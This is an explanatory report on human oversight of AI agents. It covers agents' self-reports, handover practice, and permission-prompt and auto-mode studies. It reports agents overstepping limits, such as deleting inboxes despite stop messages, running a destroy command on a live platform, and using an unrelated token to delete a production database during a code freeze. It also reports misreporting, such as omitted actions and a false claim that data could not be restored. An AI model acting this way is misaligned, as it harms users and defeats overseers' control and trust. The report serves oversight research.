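An omission is harmless if knowing about the action would not change what the person does next. In the ten-action example, the developer doesn't need to know that the agent read three files. But she might stop the release if she knew that it had removed support for the old accounts and the tests for them. A report that mentioned actions 7 and 8 instead of 5 and 9 would have the same omission score of 0.8 but be far more useful.

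Other omissions matter little because the person can see the result elsewhere. Version control software lists every changed line of code, so a programmer can easily find an edit the agent didn't report. But there may be no such list when an agent sends an email or alters a live database. The agent can also usually safely leave out failed attempts, unless the next person is likely to repeat them.

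Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder with everything in it. These were 0.3% of all actions, or roughly one for every five sessions. The study doesn't say separately how many of these the agents' reports omitted. That figure would be more informative than the average over all actions, because omitting one deletion may make a report dangerous, even if it could omit fifty file searches and still be excellent.

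Omission also covers only what the agent did. It does not include tests the agent never ran or sources it never consulted, because these do not appear in the log.

A thin report is also a weak sign that something went wrong. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher. This is a rough test, because developers revise code for many reasons. Still, it gives the developer with nineteen files little reason to judge the work by how detailed the agent's message is.

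### Shortcuts that developers use

Developers who use agents every day rarely have time to read everything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers seldom watched an agent while it worked. They checked the result afterwards, and the researchers found four shortcuts.

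One approach developers took was to treat the plan as an accurate account of the work. A participant explained that they "just look at the plan" and don't care what the agent does in between. This works when the agent follows its plan. If the agent departs from it, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's results suggest that the report may also lean towards the plan, so the developer can find that the report matches the plan even though neither matches what the agent did.

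Participants also relied on passing tests. One argued that if the tests were good enough, developers could treat the code as a black box and never read it. The tests would have to cover everything that matters, including the old accounts. The agent would also need to have run them, which the developer can make sure of by running them herself.

Others skimmed. One participant compared the agent's explanations with its changes while it worked, then checked whether the closing summary matched both. This would catch a slip that made the explanations, changes and summary disagree, but not a mistaken belief that all three shared, like the false count of old accounts.

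Finally, participants tended to trust the agent on subjects they did not know. One had to rely on it for details of an unfamiliar software library, as the developer would if she did not know the new login library. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence if the agents make mistakes independently, but two models given the same ambiguous request may misread it in the same way.

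Some participants were much stricter, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. But another participant let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design did not matter. It makes sense to review more carefully when the stakes are higher, but the reviewer has to know the stakes before reading the work.

Reviewing was hard even for these experts. One participant who only wanted to change a font size spent quite a while working out the code, because the agent had written it. When an agent revised its work, participants felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts.

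These are people's recollections of what they did, so they do not show how many mistakes people miss when they use each shortcut. Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks. Someone whose agent has worked for forty minutes has more to review and may rely on shortcuts more.

### Whether a better display helps

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, with twelve participants each, of how well people find mistakes in an agent's work. In the first, most attempts to work out the saving on aquarium passes failed. In six of those attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

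The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both learned about the assumption while the agent was working, not from its final answer.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants whether finished answers were correct. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes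 per task compared with six and a half for the others.

The study used different tasks for each summary, and each summary had only two wrong answers, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can visit the right website, search for the right thing and still copy the wrong price.

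The third study compared the original display with a new one that combined the specification with the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and could use the web freely. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Original display | New display | Hedges' g |
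|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The 41-second saving applies only when participants found an error. Across all tasks, they saved about 12 seconds. Even the larger saving is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero.

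The small gain in accuracy seems to have come from two correct answers that participants wrongly rejected with the old display but accepted with the new one. The new display does not seem to have helped them catch more mistakes, since the published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new display. This result comes from about 22 judgements, and its confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect could be large or negligible. The green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers filled in the specification from the agent's own account, and a requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met was therefore ticked. If people use their confidence to decide how much more to check, such a display could do harm even though it leaves accuracy unchanged.

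### Shift handovers in hospitals

Hospital doctors take over from a written summary at every change of shift, which pilots and drivers seldom do. The departing doctor gives the next one a document and a short spoken briefing on each patient. The new doctor has not seen the last several hours and must continue treatment that someone else began. These handovers may be a better model for work with agents than takeovers in a cockpit.

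Researchers have also tried to improve handovers between doctors and have measured them at scale. I-PASS is a training programme named after the five parts of a handover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. A contingency plan tells the new doctor what to do if, for example, a fever returns. In the synthesis, the new doctor repeats the main points back.

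The best-known evidence comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study of 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals. It compared six months before the handoff programme with the same months a year later. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and harm caused by errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. The spoken briefings still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

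The hospitals had no comparison group still working in the old way, so something else might have reduced errors. But harm that better care could not have prevented stayed about the same, which is evidence against a general change in the patients or in record-keeping. The doctors who classified each incident did not know whether it happened before or after the training. Better handovers did not guarantee safer care, since handovers improved at all nine hospitals but errors fell significantly at only six.

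Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) extended the programme to 32 hospitals in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*. Harm from poor handovers fell by 47%, but this figure comes from surveys of junior doctors who knew about the training. Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data.

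A randomised trial gave less encouraging results. In *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness*, Parent, LaGrone and colleagues (2018) tested a version of I-PASS in intensive care units, which switched to it at different times. Communication errors fell by 3%, according to Periop Leader, a trade publication. The trial found no improvement in patients' length of stay or time on a ventilator, according to PSNet's summary for clinicians.

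*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that written handovers were still better 18 months after the training, but readmission rates did not differ significantly. Many things besides handovers affect readmissions and time on a ventilator, so these studies could easily miss a modest benefit. A standard format clearly improves what doctors pass on and probably reduces errors in some hospitals, but its effect on patients' recovery is unproven.

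### What a read-back adds

Even a complete written report can't show its author whether the reader has understood it. In a read-back, the receiver restates the information so that the sender can check it against their own understanding. In Starmer and colleagues' study, the share of spoken handovers with a very good or excellent read-back rose from 31% to 83%. Nobody can tell how much the better read-backs contributed to the fall in harm, because the hospitals introduced all the parts of I-PASS together.

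The developer could do something similar before answering her agent's question. She might write, "The login code now uses the new library, both kinds of account still work, and the tests cover both. Is that right?" If the agent has removed support for the old accounts, it can correct her. Writing this also makes her turn a vague impression into definite statements, which takes more thought than typing "yes".

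A read-back catches misunderstandings between sender and receiver, but not a mistake they share, such as the belief that nobody uses the old accounts. An agent might also agree too readily with what its user says. Software that compared the developer's statements with the log and the current state of the files would give her a more independent answer, but someone would first have to test whether this works.

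### Whether the ward fits better than the cockpit

The hospital comparison fits planned handbacks and finished reports better. The new doctor and the developer both receive an account of past work, usually have minutes to absorb it, and can ask questions. The captain of Air France 447 had almost no time to ask any. The benefits of I-PASS seem to depend on the sender knowing something that the receiver needs and might not otherwise hear, and the same condition holds when an agent hands over work.

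After handing over a task, an agent usually stays available, whereas a doctor goes home. Hospitals have to train and remind people to include every part of a handover. Before the 32 hospitals in Starmer and colleagues' study introduced I-PASS, only 20% of spoken handovers regularly contained all five parts. Software can require an agent to fill in every heading, but the agent can still write something false. A doctor who has examined the patient may give a more reliable account than an agent that misread a file.

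A doctor taking over a patient can also examine them, and knows roughly what to look for because wards treat similar illnesses every day. A developer taking over an agent's task can inspect the code, but one task may have nothing in common with the next, so a fixed handover form may have no place for the fact that matters. A cockpit takeover is still the better comparison when one fault has corrupted several sources of information, or when the person has to act before they can investigate.

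A standard format would probably make agents' reports more complete, but whether it would lead people to make fewer mistakes is untested. A company could test this by giving half its developers free-form reports and the other half reports with fixed headings, then counting the errors each group approves.

### What the person has to rebuild

Someone who takes over needs to know five things, and the self-report is seldom the best source for any of them.

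| What the person needs to know | Where to find it | What the report may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The original request and any later messages | It may describe the agent's reading of the request |
| The actions done | The log | It may omit an action or include one that never happened |
| The current state | The files, database or website as they are now | It may describe a result that the agent never checked |
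| The assumptions | The agent's own list, compared with the request and the changes | It can list only assumptions the agent recognises |
| The open risks | Unchecked claims, irreversible actions and failed searches in the log | It may present the task as finished |

In Endsley's terms, the actions and the current state belong to perception, the goal and the assumptions to comprehension, and the risks to projection. A log therefore helps mostly with perception. The developer could read all 59 entries of a typical log and still not understand why the agent had dropped the old accounts.

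Software could find some of the risks for the person taking over the task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed result that has no matching check in the log. For "all tests pass", a program could look for a test run after the agent's last edit, because an earlier run would not have tested the final code. It could also list every command that is hard to undo, including any the agent left half finished.

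Assumptions are harder to recover. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies valued the lists of assumptions, but some worried about short lists, which may mean that the agent made few assumptions or that it recognised few of them. The developer can look for missing ones by asking what must be true for each important change to be right. For example, removing support for the old accounts is right only if nobody needs them, so the developer needs to check whether anyone does.

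To decide whether the old accounts should keep working, the person who inherits the task needs to know only who uses them, what the new code does with them and what the company has promised those customers. She can find the first in the database and the second in the code. The promise may exist only in an old email or a colleague's memory, where the agent never looked.

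## Deleted databases and inboxes: stopping an agent midway

The developer's agent had stopped by the time she took over, but sometimes a person has to step in while an agent is still making changes, or after it has destroyed something. Most interruptions are more ordinary. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. In 32% of the interruptions it sampled, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Still, several people have described a destructive run in detail.

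### Stop messages that had no effect

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, condensing earlier messages to fit within what the model can read at once. This removed the instruction to wait, according to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces with a description of her screenshot.

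Yue could see the agent's commands on her phone. One had a comment describing it as a "nuclear option" that would trash every older email not on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary. It is unclear from the posts that Willison reproduces whether she recovered them, though people can usually restore email from a trash folder for a while.

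Yue realised within about a minute that something was wrong, so she had situation awareness but no control that worked from where she was. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for a version dated the next day list new phrases that halt the agent, including "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and "do not do that" when it is the whole message. The software had evidently been comparing messages with a fixed list, and hers were not on it. "Stop don't do anything" may still not work, because the message has to match a listed phrase exactly. A driver who brakes hard enough overrides an automated car without having to word a command correctly. An agent needs a similar stop button that ends the program without involving the model.

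Once Yue reached the computer, stopping the agent was safe, because each deletion was separate and an inbox with half its messages missing still works.

### A cleanup that deleted the original

Three days after Yue's post, Alexey Grigorev succeeded in stopping an agent but lost far more than Yue did. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online, and described the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases to match a written description. Terraform relies on a state file, its record of what already exists, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Against Claude's advice, he had also put that website in the same setup as his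 live course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Without the state file, Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed a long list of new resources, asked the agent why it was creating so many, and cancelled the command. Terraform had already created some duplicates, so he told the agent to delete only those. While it worked, he fetched the state file from the old computer and gave it to the agent to help it tell duplicates from originals.

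Grigorev did not notice the agent replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner and simpler than removing the resources another way. That seemed logical to him, and he let it run. The command deleted the whole platform, including a database with two and a half years of homework and projects.

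Cancelling the first command was reasonable, but it left duplicates mixed with originals, and all the serious damage came from sorting them out. Grigorev was watching and read the agent's explanation, which made sense as a general rule but was wrong about what the command would delete. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake when they accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

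Grigorev expected to restore the database from one of the nightly copies, called snapshots, that AWS made automatically. The snapshots had vanished from his console too, although a log showed that AWS had made one at 2 am. He paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. This is his own account, but he blames himself more than the agent, so he had little reason to make the agent look worse than it was.

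### Deletions that were over before anyone could react

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the system when it had a problem with a login credential. It found an access token, in effect a password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to tell the hosting company, Railway, to delete a volume, a kind of virtual disk, that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

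The drivers in Schnebelen and colleagues' study had about as long before a collision, but they received a takeover request and Crane received nothing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to oversee agents during their work, because agents can take damaging or irreversible actions that a review afterward would catch too late. Watching this agent would have helped only if someone had read the command and objected before the agent sent it.

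Jason Lemkin also learned what an agent had done only afterwards. In July 2025 he was trying Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software, and had ordered a freeze on all changes. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database, Tom's Hardware reported. When he questioned the agent in the chat, it told him it could not restore the data. Lemkin later wrote, in a post quoted by LatestLY, that the agent was wrong and a rollback had worked. Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes, according to The Stack. Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

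Crane was mistaken about his backups too. Railway stored the ordinary ones on the volume the agent had deleted, so he restored a three-month-old copy. Rental firms then had no record of bookings for people arriving to collect cars. The old copy also did not match the payment system, which was still billing newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the database. Crane expected this mismatch to take weeks to clean up. Restoring one system to an earlier date can therefore create another half-finished state.

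Railway recovered the data from separate backups it kept at another site, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane confirmed the recovery. Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

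All three databases were recovered, and in each case the person or the agent had been wrong about what was recoverable. Whether someone can undo a deletion depends on copies and settings elsewhere that the agent and its user may not know about. Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but no time if a program had sent the same instruction.

These recoveries may also have been unusually lucky. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, which gave Railway a strong reason to try hard to recover the data. Another customer lost a volume through the same kind of request on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

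### When stopping is the worst choice

If a driver ignores a takeover request, a Level 3 car can usually brake to a halt, which leaves it in a reasonably safe state. Software may have no equivalent state halfway through a job.

Suppose the developer decides to keep the 2,300 customers with old accounts, and her agent starts converting their records in the live database to work with the new login code. She sees an unfamiliar message and stops the agent after 900 accounts. The old code cannot read the 900 converted records and the new code cannot read the other 1,400, so some customers cannot log in whichever version the company runs. If she had let the agent finish, the new code would have worked for everyone.

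But if the conversion was damaging the records, she was right to stop it, because every further account would have added to the loss. To choose well, she has to know whether the work is wrong or just unfinished, and she may have only seconds to decide. Drivers seldom have this problem, because braking helps in most emergencies, whatever the cause.

Databases offer a partial solution called a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If the agent converts the accounts within one transaction and the developer interrupts it, the database returns to its state before the first account was converted, so she can stop the agent before investigating.

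Rolling back a transaction can't recall a sent email or reverse a payment that another company has already made. The safest time to stop such a job is between steps, after the program has completed the current payment and recorded the result. Some agents therefore need both a control that stops everything at once, which would have suited Yue, and one that stops the agent after it finishes the current step.

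### A thousand refunds

Suppose an agent has to refund 1,000 customers $40 each by bank transfer. It works down the list, and the bank confirms the first 412 payments. The next three requests time out, so the agent cannot tell whether the bank made those payments. It stops and hands the job to a person. The remaining 585 customers have received nothing.

If she reruns the job from the top, the bank pays 412 customers twice, and possibly the three uncertain ones as well, which costs between $16,480 and $16,600. Starting at the 413th customer avoids most of this, but up to three people may still receive a second payment. If she starts at the 416th, up to three may never receive their money.

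A checkpoint is a saved record of progress from which a job can resume. If the agent saved one after every 100 payments, the latest would be at 400, and resuming from there would repeat 12 confirmed payments and perhaps the three uncertain ones. If the agent also recorded each confirmation, it could skip those 12. No record the company keeps could show whether the other three went through, because only the bank has that information.

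An idempotency key, a label unique to each payment that the agent sends with its request, solves this. If the bank receives the same label again, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The person can then rerun the whole list. The first 412 customers get nothing extra, the next three get $40 if they haven't already had it, and the last 585 get their refund.

| What the job has | Where the person restarts | Customers paid twice | Cost |
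|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | First customer | 412–415 | $16,480–16,600 |
| A checkpoint every 100 payments | 401st customer | 12–15 | $480–600 |
| A record of every confirmation | 413th customer | 0–3 | $0–120 |
| Idempotency keys | First customer | 0 | $0 |

The keys protect the company only if the bank supports them and the second run uses the same ones. An agent that writes a new script for the second run may generate new keys, and the bank would then treat every request as a new payment. A payment service may also discard old keys after a day or so. A person may take that long to answer an agent's question, so a restart that would have been safe on Friday evening could pay people twice on Monday.

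If the duplicates have already gone out, the company can take a compensating action, which is a new action meant to offset an earlier one. Here it would ask 412 people to return $40 each. If 80% of them did, about 82 would keep the money, and the company would lose roughly $3,300 plus the time spent asking.

Compensating actions can also go wrong. Grigorev's cleanup did far more harm than the duplicates it was supposed to remove. Abdelwahab writes that after making a mistake, an agent tends to carry on, and sometimes makes matters worse by trying to fix it. He works for a company whose service the agent had misused, so he isn't neutral, but Grigorev's case fits his description.

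A dry run lists the actions a job would take without taking them. Before restarting the refunds, the person expects at most 588 payments totalling $23,520. If a dry run lists 1,000 payments totalling $40,000, she can tell from the totals alone that something is wrong. Terraform can produce such a list, and the long list of new resources first alerted Grigorev. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He generates a plan, reviews it and runs the commands himself.

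Yue had also asked for a dry run, but only an instruction enforced it, and the software later condensed the conversation containing that instruction. A stronger safeguard blocks the agent from making changes until a person has approved the list of proposed changes. Fortune (2025) reported that after Lemkin's accident, Replit announced a planning-only mode and automatic separation of test and live databases.

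### Why rare actions can cause most of the harm

Very few agent actions are irreversible. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents using its models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In the coding sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the share was 0.3%, based on pattern matching for commands such as those that overwrite a project's shared history.

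Both figures are rough. Claude classified Anthropic's tool calls one at a time, so it could miss actions that are dangerous only in combination. Unpacking an archive looks harmless, but it allowed Grigorev's destroy command to delete the live platform. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's patterns would probably miss the web request that deleted Crane's database, and might wrongly count an agent deleting its own temporary files.

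To see how much a small share can matter, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which eight are irreversible, and 2% of each kind are mistakes. An ordinary mistake costs $20 to put right and an irreversible one costs $10,000. The expected losses are then

ordinary actions: 992 × 0.02 × $20 = $397

irreversible actions: 8 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $1,600

With these invented figures, the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible cause 80% of the expected loss. If both kinds of action go wrong equally often, irreversible ones cause more than half of the expected loss when each mistake does over 124 times as much damage as an ordinary one (992/8). If only 0.3% of actions were irreversible, that threshold would be about 332 times.

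Everyday experience would mislead the company about this risk. The chance that all eight irreversible actions go well is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. In most batches of 1,000 actions, the company would therefore spend around $400 on small repairs and might conclude that the agent was safe to leave alone.

It would make sense to have a person check those eight actions and ignore most of the others, but the company or the agent has to know which eight they are. When Crane asked his agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. An agent's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of what went wrong, but if this one is right, the agent would not have put the deletion on a list of dangerous actions.

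### Too little time, or too little left to undo

A late takeover request leaves a driver almost no time to act, like the half second before the test cars in Chengdu left their lane. The driver could still prevent the crash by reacting quickly enough, or with an earlier warning. But once an agent has deleted the only copy of a database, the person who takes over can't get it back, no matter how quickly they react or how well they understand the situation. Their position is more hopeless than the driver's, though the driver usually has much more to lose.

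Unlike carmakers, software designers can postpone the effect of an action. Since Crane's accident, Railway has held deletions requested by programs for 48 hours before carrying them out. The equivalent time budget for a driver under Regulation 157 is normally ten seconds.

The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Grigorev discovered his quickly because the course platform was down, but a company that opens its old tax records once a year could easily miss a two-day window. The delay also has to cover the kind of deletion that occurred. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same rescue as Crane. The reply said the two cases were very different because Railway's safeguards applied to the loss of a whole volume.

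Some actions can't wait two days. A customer expects a booking confirmation at once, and someone who has accidentally published a password wants it removed immediately. If an action can't be delayed or reversed, a person has to catch any mistake before the agent acts, usually by reading a permission prompt.

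## Permission prompts in Claude Code: do people catch the dangerous command?

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The developer might answer dozens of these prompts during a forty-minute run. Most will be for routine steps such as running the tests, so the prompts protect her only if she is still reading them when one is for a command that would delete customer records.

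Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people keep reading permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

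Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, where a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews Claude's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
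|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a person's approval in addition to auto mode would have helped very little. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6% instead of 89.0%. People might read less carefully, though, if they knew an automated check had already approved the command.

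Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%, so sampling error is a minor concern. The larger concern is that the testers may not have behaved like people doing their own work.

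The testers had little to lose, since the code was not theirs and no customers depended on it. Some may have recognised the command as dangerous and reasoned that it couldn't hurt anyone in a test environment. A developer would probably take more care with her own company's database. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

The testers' expertise is also unclear. Anthropic calls them professional testers, but paid developers in its chart caption, as quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If many of them could not read shell commands well, the result partly reflects their knowledge rather than their attention.

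Anthropic published the figures while announcing and defending its decision to make auto mode the default on most of its plans. It seems not to have published a full paper with the list of commands or the testers' instructions. It also did not report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused in this study. Without that number, 89% is hard to interpret, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

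Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* fills part of this gap. In March 2026, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's own staff, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

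The fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. If the vendor chose at random when the command appeared, the fall shows the effect of a longer session. Otherwise, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may just have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Even if the fall is real, it explains only a small part of the result. About 83% of testers approved a dangerous command that appeared early, before they could have become tired of prompts in that session. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in other work, not cared, or not recognised the danger.

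No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### A shorter test with more to refuse

People did much better in the closest independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

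The 34 participants who had to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, so they were not just refusing everything. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount of money or the data involved. The study took about eleven minutes. More than a third of the prompts were for actions the user had not requested, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of harmless ones.

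The two studies also measured different things. Yan's participants approved an unrequested phone call to confirm a flight 88% of the time and a public post about the user's travels 21% of the time. Many probably read the prompt about the phone call and liked the idea, so approving an unauthorised action is not always a failure of attention.

Results from Yan's other two groups cast doubt on whether asking people less often would help. For one group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unauthorised ones, to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the unauthorised actions, no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts.

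The last group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. They saw about eleven prompts each, and only 39.6% of the unauthorised actions were blocked. Participants approved most of the rest when asked. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan did not test this explanation. Eighteen prompts may also be too few for fatigue to matter, in which case removing some would not help.

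### Boredom, habit and trust

People can miss a dangerous command for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something rare, and it declines when little happens, as in the studies Bainbridge cited. A developer watching her agent's commands scroll past is in a similar position. Anthropic's testers had more to do, because the agent waited for an answer each time.

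Habituation happens when a person responds less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequences. Someone who has clicked "approve" fifty times may click it again before reading the command. Habituation should depend more on how many similar prompts the person has seen than on how many hours they have worked.

Trust changes what people expect to happen, so it can mislead them even when they are looking directly at the problem. Psychologists call it complacency when people check an automated system less than its errors warrant, and automation bias when they give its output more weight than it deserves. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both in 2010.

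The best-known driving example is a test-track experiment at Volvo, which Victor and colleagues published in 2018. Almost 30% of participants let the semi-autonomous car drive straight into an obstacle even though they were paying attention, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Boredom and wandering eyes don't explain the collisions, because the drivers were watching the obstacle.

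The developer could make the same mistake by reading a command that deletes a folder, understanding it, and approving it because the agent has been right all afternoon. Reminding her to read the prompts would not prevent this, because she did read the command.

Anthropic's experiment can't separate habituation, boredom and trust, because by the fifty-first prompt a tester had clicked more often, worked for longer and seen more of the agent's actions turn out well. The steep fall fits habituation best, but the other two probably contributed. Another experiment could separate them by giving some people ten prompts and others fifty in the same half hour. If only the number of prompts matters, boredom is not the main cause. A third group could see the agent make an obvious mistake early on, which would reduce their trust without changing how often they click.

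A habit of approving may also develop over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Reviewers approved the code in 27.9% of their earliest reviews and 42.4% of their latest. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

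Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely cause, but they could not measure the quality of the code. If the agents' code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. Submissions did not get smaller, so their size does not explain the change, but better code still could.

Trust in an agent can also affect people who are working hard. In an experiment Anthropic published in October 2026, 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers secretly assigned the agent one of two reasonable options to argue for. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched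 in 60% of cases when the agent argued against it and in 6% when the agent agreed.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that following a good argument for a reasonable option isn't an error, and the agent had much less influence on the analysts' final recommendations. TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and had the option of saying they didn't know. When an AI gave them wrong suggestions, they chose that option much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the suggestions, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

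*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a failure that none of these explanations covers. In the study, 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They were still paying attention, since they ran tests and inspected the results, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people usually missed the defect as on the others.

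| Evidence | Likeliest explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance studies cited by Bainbridge | Attention declines when little happens | Low motivation, though participants were highly motivated |
| Volvo's test track | Drivers expected the car to react | Slow reactions once they realised it would not |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | Unclear | Existing habits, nothing at stake, unfamiliar commands |
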